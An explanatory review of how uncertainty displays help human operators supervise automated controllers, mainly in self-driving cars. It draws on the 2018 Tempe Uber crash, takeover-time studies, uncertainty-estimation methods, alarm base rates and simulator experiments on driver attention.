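# Showing operators how uncertain an automated controller is, and whether they intervene in time

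## What an uncertainty display is for, and how to measure a timely intervention

An uncertainty display shows a human supervisor how likely an automated system is to be wrong or to fail soon. It can be a number, a bar, a colour or an alarm with several levels. Researchers have tested such displays with drivers of automated cars, pilots, people running simulated industrial processes and people taking advice from AI software. They hope that people who can see when the automation is likely to go wrong will intervene earlier, and will leave it alone when it is working well. The *controller* is the automated system that acts on the vehicle, plant or network, and the *operator* is the person who supervises it and can override it, including a driver on standby.

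### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The automated controller was driving, and one operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

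| Seconds before impact | Controller | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | | looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | first detects the pedestrian, labels her "vehicle" | looking down |
| 5.2 | changes the label to "other" (unknown object) | looking down |
| 4.2 | "vehicle" | looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | looking down |
| 2.6 | "bicycle" | looking down |
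| 1.5 | "other", partly in the car's lane | looking down |
| 1.2 | "bicycle", fully in the car's path; registers an emergency, gives no alert | looking down |
| about 1 | holds back braking | looks up |
| 0.2 | sounds its first alert about the hazard | looking ahead |
| 0.02 | | begins to steer |

The controller never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay put or travel along the next lane. Once it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber told investigators that it had built in this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to recognise the hazard in the meantime.

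The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start responding. The estimate allows 2.1 seconds for the car to stop from 44 mph. That is cautious, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time, so braking could have started as late as about one second before the car would have reached the pedestrian. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late by either calculation.

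For about four seconds, the log showed that the classification was unstable, but the operator saw none of this. The tablet on the centre console showed only the route and the car's movement. Whether an uncertainty display would have saved the woman is conjecture. A bar on the tablet would have done little to help someone looking at a phone, and software that relabels one object this often may also relabel many harmless ones. Uber also expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not when the software misclassified an object.

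### What an operator can be told

The operator's job in Tempe was supervisory control: the controller does the moment-to-moment work, and a person watches it and its surroundings and takes over when something goes wrong. Uber's operators had to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, watch the road and the system, and note unusual events on the tablet. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they detect fewer of them when the system seldom fails.

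Information from the controller might help, depending on what it describes. A figure for average reliability, such as 98 junctions handled in every 100, helps the operator judge how much watching is worthwhile in general, but not which two junctions will cause trouble. A display of current uncertainty changes with the situation, showing more uncertainty in fog or at confusing road works, and leaves the operator to decide what to do. A *takeover request* is an explicit demand by an automated vehicle that the driver resume control, so it leaves the driver much less to decide. The Tempe operator responded to something close to a takeover request on the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert announced that the controller was disengaging, and she took manual control 3 seconds later.

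### From warning to action

After a warning, an operator has to notice it, understand the situation behind it, decide whether to override, and act. Understanding the situation can take the longest, because a driver who looks up from a book has to perceive the elements of the scene, comprehend what they mean and project what they will do next. These three steps come from a standard model of situation awareness that Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues use in *Automation Transparency*.

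Lead time is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which intervention still helps. The safety margin is what remains of it after the four steps:

margin = lead time − (noticing + understanding + deciding + acting)

A negative margin means that the operator was too late. The sum is a simplification, because the steps overlap and people sometimes act before they have understood. According to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), Marberger and colleagues used a similar calculation in 2017, measuring a driver's availability as the time available minus the time required for a safe takeover. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) say that cars should be designed to allow the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The same subtraction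 should work for a chemical plant or a power network, but that is an inference, and the timings here all come from driving.

*Takeover time* is the time from a takeover request to the driver's first control input. Definitions of an input differ between studies. Some include putting hands on the wheel, while Liang and colleagues require a conscious steering or braking action, which researchers usually detect when the wheel or brake pedal moves past a small threshold. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average was 2.72 seconds and study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, so a car that allows only the average takeover time gives many drivers too little time.

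The time left to intervene depends heavily on the source of the first warning. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning during automated driving. Volvo's simulations for the NTSB suggest that this warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. A full stop needs one to two of those seconds, which leaves a lead time of about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, less than the average takeover time. (The car's automatic brakes, which Uber had also switched off, would have avoided the collision without the driver's help in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulated variations.) The controller's labels had begun to change 5.2 seconds before impact. A cue at that point would have been much less certain, but it would have left a lead time of roughly three to four seconds.

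An early cue can also widen the margin of a driver who still waits for the takeover request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is closing on a stopped lorry and issues a takeover request 6 seconds before the last moment at which steering around it will work. Anna has no uncertainty display and is reading. She needs 0.5 seconds to notice the request, 2.5 to understand the scene, 1 to decide and 1 to carry out the manoeuvre, a total of 5 seconds, which leaves a margin of 1. Ben has a display that began to show rising uncertainty 14 seconds before the request, and he has already looked up and seen the lorry. He needs 0.5 seconds to notice the request, 0.5 to confirm what he knows, 1 to decide and 1 to act, which leaves a margin of 3 seconds. If both touch the brake 2 seconds after the request, Anna by reflex and Ben on purpose, their takeover times are identical, and a researcher who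 recorded only those times would conclude that the display had no effect. If Ben had acted on the display itself, taking 2 seconds to notice it, 3 to understand the scene and 2 to decide and act, his margin would have been 20 − 7 = 13 seconds.

Kunze and colleagues found something like Ben's case in a driving simulator. Their 34 participants worked on a visual search task during a 20-minute automated motorway drive. One group had a display showing an animated heartbeat, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog thickened. The heartbeat had been at its maximum for 40 seconds when the car, approaching a stopped vehicle, issued a takeover request. The safety measure was the minimum *time to collision* during the takeover. Time to collision is the number of seconds left before impact if speeds and paths don't change, so a lower minimum means the driver came closer to crashing. The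 minimum averaged 2.77 seconds with the display and 1.64 without. Takeover times were 2.09 seconds with the display and 2.36 without, which was not a statistically significant difference.

Liang and colleagues warn that a long minimum time to collision can simply reflect abrupt braking. That seems unlikely here, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how hard they braked or accelerated, and the drivers with the display swerved less sharply. More likely, the drivers with the display already partly understood the situation before the request came. The study was small, though, with a single failure per driver and fog as the only source of uncertainty.

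### Four outcomes, and the trouble with speed

Whether an override was a good idea depends on what the controller would have done without it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Controller would have failed | Controller would have coped |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator overrides** | Correct intervention | Unnecessary intervention |
| **Operator leaves it alone** | Miss | Correct restraint |

An override that comes too late to prevent harm should be counted as a miss. The Tempe operator took the wheel, and the log records that she disengaged the controller, but this happened 0.02 seconds before impact and made no difference.

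Reaction speed cannot tell these outcomes apart. Imagine 1,000 moments at which a display shows raised uncertainty, 20 of which would end in failure. An operator who grabs the controls every time will be very fast and will catch all 20, at the price of 980 unnecessary interventions. Another operator looks first, catches 18 and overrides needlessly 30 times. A stopwatch favours the first operator, and most people who had to ride in the car would favour the second. (Whether 2 extra misses are worth 950 fewer interruptions depends on what a miss costs, and for a pedestrian the answer may differ.)

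Takeover speed can be a misleading measure even when every override is warranted. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers with 5 seconds before the hazard took over in 2.10 seconds on average, while drivers with 7 seconds took 2.89. The recommendation was still to give drivers at least 7 seconds. Tight deadlines make takeovers faster but worse, because drivers under pressure tend to overreact.

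Overrides outside a simulator are also hard to judge, because once the operator has braked, nobody can see whether the controller would have braked too. Uber asked its operators to sort their own interventions by pressing one of two icons, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for a harmless one, but this records only the operator's opinion of what would have happened. Replaying the recorded scene in simulation gives better evidence, though it depends on how faithful the simulation is. Simulator experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter decides in advance when the controller will fail, which is one reason so much of the research uses them.

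### Trust, warnings and silence

*Trust calibration* is the match between the operator's trust and what the controller can do at that moment. Too much trust leads to missed failures, and too little leads to needless overrides or to switching the automation off. Kunze and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Lee and See, also consider the resolution of trust, which is how finely it follows differences in capability. An operator who trusts a controller "about 80 per cent" in all weather may have the right level of trust on average but the wrong level in nearly every situation where it matters.

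In their experiment, a general warning was not enough. The experimenters told all the participants beforehand that automated driving systems can fail, and everyone's scene included fog, but only the group with the display reported less trust as visibility fell. This result supports only a limited conclusion, because the heartbeat was designed to follow the fog. The participants calibrated their trust to the display, and whether they also calibrated it to the controller depends on how well the display reflects the controller's uncertainty.

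An operator can depend on a display in two ways. One is to act on its warnings. How sensible that is depends on the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are followed by a real failure. A long run of false warnings can produce the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond late or not at all. The other is to treat the absence of a warning as permission to attend to something else, which is dangerous when failures occur without warning. A system can deserve one kind of dependence and not the other. In the 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the tablet presented nothing that needed the operator's input. That was weak evidence of safety, because the controller was designed to give no alert at the moment it registered an emergency.

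The first of two expectations to test is that the display prepares the operator to intervene. If so, rising uncertainty on the display should draw the operator's attention back to the controller, and the operator should understand much of the situation before any takeover request. Correct interventions should then come earlier, without a matching rise in unnecessary ones. The simulator result above fits this expectation.

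The second expectation is that the operator stops using the signal the display adds. Kunze and colleagues also found some support for this. Participants with the heartbeat display reported significantly more effort and particularly disliked having to keep checking it, and the researchers doubted that people would keep doing so with a system that was performing safely. Earlier warnings would not necessarily help, because drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm, as Liang and colleagues note. Both expectations could hold for the same person, the first during a short experiment and the second after some months of routine use, but a 20-minute drive with one failure can only test the first.

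## Where the displayed uncertainty comes from and how much warning it gives

An uncertainty display can prepare an operator only if the uncertainty estimate rises before the controller fails. The main simulator experiments did not test this, because the researchers scripted the displayed values instead of computing them from a controller. In a real vehicle or plant, software must compute the estimate while the controller runs. The controller is often a neural network, a program that has learned from examples to turn camera images or sensor readings into labels, planned paths or control commands.

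### Randomness and ignorance

A controller can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is randomness in the world, called *aleatoric* uncertainty. A pedestrian at the kerb may step out or stay put, for example, and no amount of training would let the controller predict which. The second is ignorance, called *epistemic* uncertainty. A controller that has only driven on sunny roads is uncertain in its first snowfall because it lacks knowledge that more examples could supply.

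The two kinds of uncertainty seem to call for different responses. With the pedestrian, the controller may be interpreting the scene correctly, and the operator should get ready and perhaps slow the car down. Taking over may gain little, since the operator can't predict what the pedestrian will do either. In the snow, the operator may have information that the controller lacks, which is a much better reason to override. This reasoning follows from the definitions, not from an experiment with operators. If the display adds the two together in a single bar, the operator can't tell which response fits.

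The boundary between aleatoric uncertainty (randomness) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) is less firm than the names suggest. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that giving a model an extra input can turn randomness into ignorance. If a controller receives only a pedestrian's position, whether she steps into the road looks random. If it also receives the direction of her gaze, her movement becomes partly predictable, but the controller needs training examples of many more combinations of position and gaze. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the usual two-way split contradicts itself. The split is still useful as a rough way to ask whether more training data would have prevented a given warning.

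### How software produces the figure

The uncertainty figure that takes the least computation comes from the network's own output. A network that labels objects gives each label a score, and the softmax function raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2 for "cyclist", 1 for "vehicle" and 0 for "other" become 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so a display could show the remaining 33 per cent as uncertainty. These *output probabilities* only compare the labels with one another, and they add up to 100 per cent even if the object in front of the camera resembles nothing in the training data.

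Many controllers output a steering angle or a path without any probabilities. An *ensemble* can supply an uncertainty figure for these. Engineers train the same network several times, from different random starting points and with the examples in a different order, and feed every copy the same image. The uncertainty figure is the standard deviation of the copies' outputs, a measure of spread. If five copies propose steering angles of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees, the standard deviation is about half a degree. If they propose −8, 1, 4, 12 and 2 degrees, the average hardly changes, but the standard deviation is about 7 degrees. An ensemble misses errors that its members share. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, which compares methods for networks that stand in for engineering simulations, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) note that members with similar solutions give a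 narrow spread even when their common answer is wrong.

*Monte Carlo dropout* imitates an ensemble with one network. The software switches off a random few per cent of the network's internal units, records the answer, and repeats this with other units switched off. The spread of the answers is again the uncertainty figure. It measures how much the answer depends on particular units. The method doesn't compare the scene with the training data, so the figure is not guaranteed to grow when the scene is unfamiliar. The method can also be slow. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports that 32 passes through a small steering network took 13.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.5 milliseconds for an ensemble of five.

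With either kind of sampling, a wide spread in the proposed actions can be harmless when more than one action would work. If a robot can pass an obstacle safely on either side, its controller may propose left half the time and right the other half. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore sort the proposed actions into bins and calculate their entropy, which is low when the proposals form a few tight clusters and high when they are widely scattered.

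Other methods measure *distance from the training data*. Römer and colleagues use two extra networks. The first has fixed random settings, and the second is trained to copy the first's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar kinds of observations, and the size of the difference is the novelty score. Tangsali and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from learned reference points. Both methods measure distance between the network's internal representations of scenes, so they miss an unfamiliar scene if its representation is close to that of a familiar one. They also react to harmless novelty, since a controller may work well in situations it wasn't trained on. For this reason, Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only when the novelty score and the scatter of proposed actions are both high over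 a short period.

*Conformal prediction* sets the level at which a score from any of these methods should trigger an alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a simple version. Suppose engineers record the highest score in each of 100 successful runs, sort the 100 values from low to high and set the threshold at the 96th. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is just under 5 per cent. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots, lets the threshold vary during a run but gives the same kind of guarantee.

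*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that the guarantee holds only for successful runs in familiar conditions, but an operator most needs the display when conditions have changed. The guarantee also sets no minimum for the share of failures caught, so a score unrelated to failure could satisfy it.

### Calibration and discrimination

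*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. *Discrimination* is how well a signal separates the cases in which the controller fails from those in which it copes. A signal can have either without the other. Suppose a car goes through 100 junctions and its controller fails at 10 of them, and compare two displays of the risk of failure:

| | At the 10 junctions where it fails | At the 90 where it copes |
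|---|---|---|
| **Display A** | 10% | 10% |
| **Display B** | 60% | 50% |

Display A is perfectly calibrated, because the controller fails at exactly 10 per cent of the junctions marked 10 per cent, but it is useless for deciding when to look up. Display B is badly calibrated, because the controller fails at none of the junctions marked 50 per cent and all of those marked 60 per cent. Yet an alarm set to sound when Display B shows more than 55 per cent would catch every failure with no false warnings.

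Researchers often report discrimination as the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Display A has an AUROC of 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and Display B has 100 per cent.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. An engineer can collect new cases and rescale the numbers until they match the observed frequencies, as Tangsali and colleagues did successfully for conditions like those in training. If rescaling only stretches or shrinks the scale, the scores stay in the same order, so discrimination doesn't change. An alarm depends mostly on discrimination, but a percentage that the operator weighs against her own judgement also needs to be well calibrated.

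### Confident errors in unfamiliar states

Output probabilities can be highest where they are least reliable. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, are almost always confident about inputs far from anything in their training. The score for each label forms a surface of flat pieces, like a folded sheet of paper. Beyond the last fold, the scores continue in straight lines, so the gap between the top two usually keeps widening as the input becomes more extreme, even though the network has gained no evidence for its answer. With two labels, softmax turns a gap of 1 into 73 per cent confidence, a gap of 2 into 88 per cent and a gap of 10 into 99.995 per cent.

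Every pixel has a maximum brightness, so a camera image can't become extreme without limit, and the argument doesn't apply directly to a road in fog. But measurements on degraded images show a similar problem. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested networks that outlined tumours on artificially degraded brain scans. A single network's confidence barely changed, although its calibration got worse. Disagreement among three networks rose by about 23 per cent under severe brightness distortion and 31 per cent under severe blur. A display based on that disagreement would therefore have shown some increase in uncertainty that a display based on the single network's confidence would have mostly missed.

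An uncertainty signal may rise and still fail to show where the errors are. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) degraded images until the overlap between the network's outlines and the correct ones fell from 0.764 to 0.186, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The AUROC of the uncertainty signal fell from 0.765 to 0.655. Guessing scores 0.5, so the signal lost about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing, though the paper describes the change as a 14 per cent drop. Slight noise and blur were enough to cause most of that loss. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also found that, for classifiers that abstain when unsure, abstaining became a worse way of avoiding errors as the inputs moved further from the training data.

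A driving controller can also detect a hazard correctly and still plan badly. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that DiffusionDrive, a driving network, had detected the other road user before 95.9 per cent of its simulated collisions. (The test was lenient, requiring detection at least half the time at 5 to 35 metres, but moving that limit changed the result little.) The Tempe car, by contrast, kept changing its label for the pedestrian. The displayed uncertainty has to come from the part of the controller that is about to fail, because a display based on detection confidence might have reacted in Tempe but could easily have shown little uncertainty before most of DiffusionDrive's collisions.

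### Measured warning times in driving

Grewal and colleagues tested ensembles and dropout on a lane-keeping network in a driving simulator at 30 mph. The network had been trained only in sunshine, and they tested it in rain, snow, fog and darkness. They also tested deliberately faulty versions in sunshine. In total, the cars left the track 265 times.

Traffic makes the task harder. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a separate monitor to predict whether the path a network plans for a car among other road users would end in a collision. The monitor uses the planner's internal data and forecasts. They tested it on recordings of real driving, where they counted a plan as a collision if it came within one metre of another road user. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing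 for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a similar but simpler probe on simulated crashes, traffic-light and stop-sign violations and wrong turns, and tested it on new routes. Both monitors learned from examples of failure, so they predict failure directly. A display could show their output in the same way as an uncertainty estimate.

| Study | Signal | False alarms | Failures caught | Warning before failure |
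|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grewal and colleagues | ensemble of five | 19%, 19% and 29% of warnings | 100%, 97% and 84% | at 1, 2 and 3 s |
| Grewal and colleagues | dropout, 32 passes | 61%, 62% and 66% of warnings | 98%, 95% and 83% | at 1, 2 and 3 s |
| Xiong and colleagues | trained monitor, strict setting | one every 2 minutes | 34–54% | from 3 s before, or during |
| Xiong and colleagues | trained monitor, lenient setting | one every 30 seconds | 71–84% | from 3 s before, or during |
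| Liang, Lou and colleagues | trained probe, new routes of the same benchmark | 2.7–6.4% of safe frames | 69–72% | 1.07–1.18 s on average |
| Liang, Lou and colleagues | trained probe, routes from another benchmark | 2.8–5.6% of safe frames | 50–68% | 0.73–1.16 s on average |

The studies count false alarms differently, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. The lane-keeping results also somewhat overstate performance, because Grewal and colleagues reported each method at the threshold that worked best in their tests. Liang, Lou and colleagues fixed their thresholds beforehand, as anyone installing a monitor in a car would have to.

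The ensemble did well, especially in the most extreme weather, where it predicted every failure 3 seconds ahead. In milder rain, fog and snow, it predicted only 70 per cent of failures that early. A small departure from the training conditions can cause a failure without producing much disagreement among the ensemble's models.

Dropout uncertainty predicted failures less well in traffic than in lane-keeping. In Xiong and colleagues' simulated emergencies, its AUROC was 50 per cent, no better than chance, although with only 14 scenes the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 41 to 63. On recorded driving it reached 64 per cent, compared with 90 for the trained monitor. One likely reason is that generic uncertainty responds more to strangeness than to danger. Lane-keeping failures mostly came from strange-looking images or badly trained networks, whereas a bad plan can lead to a collision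 on an ordinary-looking street.

Liang, Lou and colleagues count a missed failure as zero seconds of warning and ignore alarms that come more than 2 seconds before a failure. Dividing their averages by the share of failures caught gives about 1.5 to 1.8 seconds of warning for the failures the probe caught, which is less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The true lead time is shorter still, because these measurements run up to the failure itself rather than the last chance to prevent it. The probe may sometimes have reacted more than 2 seconds before a failure. Extending the limit to 3 seconds on the original test routes raised the average warning to between 0.98 and 1.71 seconds, with misses still counted as zero.

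Warnings this short suit an automatic brake better than a person. When Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to an automatic brake, the share of simulated emergencies that ended in a collision fell from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. More than half of the emergencies in which another vehicle approached head-on still ended in a collision. The experiment involved no drivers, but the benefit would probably be smaller with an operator, who would have to look up first.

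Better estimation can't remove every limit on warning time. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) tested an alerting system on simulated accidents filmed from the roadside. Vehicles crossing from the side sometimes came into view less than 2 seconds before impact, so the camera could not have detected them earlier. Slower changes, such as fog that thickens over minutes, could allow a long warning like the one in Kunze and colleagues' experiment.

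### Why most warnings of rare failures are false

The positive predictive value of a warning depends on how rare failures are. Divide the operating time into intervals, and let *b* be the share of intervals in which the controller would fail. Let *h* be the hit rate, the share of those failures that set off a warning, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of safe intervals that set one off. Warnings of real failures then make up *hb* of all intervals, and false warnings make up *f*(1 − *b*). Bayes' rule divides the real warnings by all the warnings:

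positive predictive value = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose the controller fails in 1 of every 1,000 intervals, and compare a lenient threshold, with a 95 per cent hit rate and 5 per cent false alarms, with a strict one, with a 60 per cent hit rate and 0.1 per cent false alarms. Over 100,000 intervals, 100 of which end in failure, the result is:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
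| Failures with a warning | 95 | 60 |
| Failures without a warning | 5 | 40 |
| False warnings | 4,995 | about 100 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 1.9% | 37.5% |

About 98 of every 100 warnings from the lenient monitor are false, even though it looks excellent on paper. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument about collision warnings in cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Because collisions are so rare, most warnings will be false even when the detector is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

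Before any warning, the odds of failure are 1 to 999. In the odds form of the rule, a warning multiplies them by *h*/*f*, the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate, which is 19 for the lenient threshold and 600 for the strict one. For a warning to be right half the time, this ratio would have to be 999. Liang, Lou and colleagues' best result on new routes, with the threshold adjusted afterwards to allow 5 per cent false alarms, was to flag 60 per cent of the frames that came shortly before a failure, a ratio of 12. If 1 frame in 1,000 came shortly before a failure, about 1.2 per cent of the flagged frames would be real warnings.

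Improving the controller makes the warnings even less believable. If engineers cut failures to 1 in 10,000 intervals without changing the monitor, the share of warnings that are real under the strict threshold falls from 37.5 to 5.7 per cent.

In the example, the strict threshold misses 40 failures instead of 5, and an operator who has learned to relax when the display shows no warning gets no help with any of them. Both settings could easily belong to the same monitor. If the scores in safe and failing intervals follow bell curves of equal width, each setting implies that the centres of the curves lie about 3.3 standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold therefore only trades false warnings against misses, and reducing both requires a signal that better separates safe intervals from failing ones.

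A strict threshold also shortens the lead time for the failures it catches. Suppose the uncertainty score climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the last 10 seconds before a failure. An alarm set at 0.3 sounds 7 seconds before the failure, and one set at 0.8 sounds 2 seconds before. Jones describes the same trade-off for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An earlier alert gives the driver a better chance of avoiding the hazard but is also more likely to be unnecessary, because a hazard that looks threatening 7 seconds ahead often resolves itself.

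## Whether operators notice the display and keep using it

An early warning doesn't increase the safety margin until the operator sees it. In a car that drives itself almost all the time, she may well be watching a film or answering messages when the uncertainty starts to rise, so the display has to draw her attention away from what she is doing.

### Checking the display and being drawn to it

An operator may look at a display because she decides to check it or because a change in it, such as a flashing light, draws her eye. In the *SEEV model*, four influences affect where people look: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024) use this model to interpret their results in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*. A flashing light draws the eye because of its salience, which is how strongly it stands out. Deliberate checking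 depends more on how far the eyes have to travel (effort), how often the operator expects to find something new (expectancy), and how much the information matters to her (value).

A slowly climbing bar isn't very salient. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) lists colour, size, orientation, contrast and animation as the features that stand out most at a single glance. A bar that grows and turns red uses at least two of them. But these features stand out by contrast, and a slow bar looks almost the same from one moment to the next. A bar that climbs from 20 to 80 per cent over a minute moves only one percentage point per second. People can miss much larger changes when their attention is elsewhere, an effect called change blindness. An operator who glanced at the bar would probably see at once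 that it was red, but no sudden change prompts her to glance. This is an inference from research on vision, since the studies below did not compare slow and fast changes.

Operators have to check a slowly changing display deliberately, which takes time away from other tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bar starts to rise 10 seconds before the last moment at which intervening helps, and that a driver needs 4 seconds to understand, decide and act once she has seen it. She then has to look within the first 6 seconds. If she checks every 20 seconds, the chance that she does so is 6/20, or 30 per cent. To be certain of catching the change, she would have to check every 6 seconds. If each check took one second, she would spend a sixth of the drive looking at a bar that rarely changes. After enough uneventful checks, she would expect less from it and probably look less often.

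With a longer warning, the operator can spend much less time checking. If the bar started to rise a minute ahead, as it might in slowly thickening fog, a check every 56 seconds would be enough and would take less than 2 per cent of her time. Even with a long warning, though, participants in the heartbeat experiment disliked having to keep checking.

### A bar beside a film

Gerber and colleagues tested both routes in a driving simulator. Participants watched short documentaries during a 14-minute automated drive from a city centre, along a highway and into the suburbs. The documentaries played on a simulated head-up display, which puts an image in the driver's view of the road. The researchers divided 215 people into four groups:

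- The baseline group saw only the documentaries.
- The bar group also saw wing-shaped bars next to the picture, which grew and turned from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose.
- In the interruption group, the words "check environment" replaced the picture whenever uncertainty passed a fixed threshold, while the sound continued.
- The combination group had both the bars and the interruptions.

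The bars left participants to decide whether to stop watching, while the interruptions took that decision away from them.

The uncertainty values came from human judgement, not from a controller. Eighteen specialists in automated driving watched the recorded drive and turned a mouse wheel to rate it continuously from 0 (stable) to 9 (unstable). Each chose to judge the stability of either the surroundings, the machine's perception, the machine's decisions or the decisions a human would face. The researchers averaged the ratings, so the display followed how difficult the drive looked to experts. An ensemble or a trained monitor might have produced quite different peaks in uncertainty.

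Participants had reasons to look at both the road and the film. They pressed a button whenever they saw a green sign with a white X, which the researchers had edited into the scene, and afterwards they answered a quiz about the documentaries. The researchers told them to prioritize the signs. They measured how long the 209 participants with usable gaze recordings looked at the picture area.

| Group | Whole drive | Uncertainty low or medium | Uncertainty high |
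|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 473 s | 430 s | 44 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s | 46 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s | 352 s | 25 s |
| Both | 355 s | 332 s | 23 s |

(The last column is the difference between the other two, before rounding.)

The bar group looked at the film 39 seconds longer than the baseline group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more, so the study doesn't establish that bars make people less watchful, though it does make a large improvement in watchfulness unlikely. While the bars were red, people who had only the bars looked at the film for about as long as people who had no bars (46 seconds versus 44).

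Both interruption conditions reduced viewing significantly, by 97 seconds with interruptions alone and by 119 with the combination. About four-fifths of each reduction (78 and 98 seconds) came while the film was playing normally, so removing the picture explains only a small part of it. After an interruption, participants kept looking up at the road at intervals without any prompt, which Gerber and colleagues call "echoes". They suggest that the message may have reminded people of their responsibility to monitor the car, but they didn't test this.

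It is less clear whether the bars added anything to the interruptions. The combination group watched for 22 seconds less than the interruption group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gerber and colleagues nevertheless argue that the bars gave useful advance warning when an interruption followed. They base this on heat maps, which show where a group's gaze was concentrated in each frame of the drive. The combination group seemed to look away from the film earlier as the car joined the highway. Near the end of the drive, when a pedestrian appeared about to cross without looking, this group also seemed more likely to keep watching him after the picture came back. These patterns are weaker evidence than the measured watching times, because one researcher picked them out by viewing the heat maps in slow motion and discussing them with colleagues.

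The experiment measured where participants looked but did not test takeovers. The drive was a film, so participants could not change what the car did, and nobody knows whether the extra looking would have led to earlier correct interventions. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the green signs they spotted or how quickly they responded. The paper gives identical test results for these two measures, so one of them may be a copying error. The head-up display was also partly transparent, so the gaze figures would count someone looking through it at the road as watching the film.

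Interrupting people had little effect on their quiz performance or usability ratings. The median number of wrong answers was one or two out of 13 in every group. Median usability ratings were about 56 out of 100 throughout, even though one group spent more than two and a half minutes longer than another looking at the film. A designer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the interruptions. How often a controller can interrupt before people object is a separate problem, discussed later with the question of when it should ask for help.

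### Numbers, bars, colours and overlays

Once the operator looks at the display, she has to recognise the level of uncertainty quickly. A number is precise, but she has to look straight at it to read it. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which graphics communicated uncertainty as effectively as words or numbers, and people matched different types of display to reliability levels with similar accuracy. The choice between a number and a bar may therefore not matter much for an operator who is already paying attention.

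Their own experiment compared 11 visual variables, such as hue, size, transparency and flashing rate. The 46 participants used a computer monitor and did not drive. Each saw a road scene with overlays that represented the car's uncertainty either about steering or about braking and accelerating. For each variable, participants put three versions in order of urgency and then rated the variable's suitability from 0 to 100. A sorting score of 1 meant that everyone chose the same order, and random sorting would give about 0.5.

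Hue performed best. A scale from blue through purple to red scored 0.96 for steering and 0.99 for braking and accelerating, with average preference ratings of 83 and 79. Transparency was the next most popular, at 68 and 59, followed closely by flashing rate. By contrast, the coarseness of a pattern scored 0.52 for braking and accelerating, meaning that participants hardly agreed on which end was urgent.

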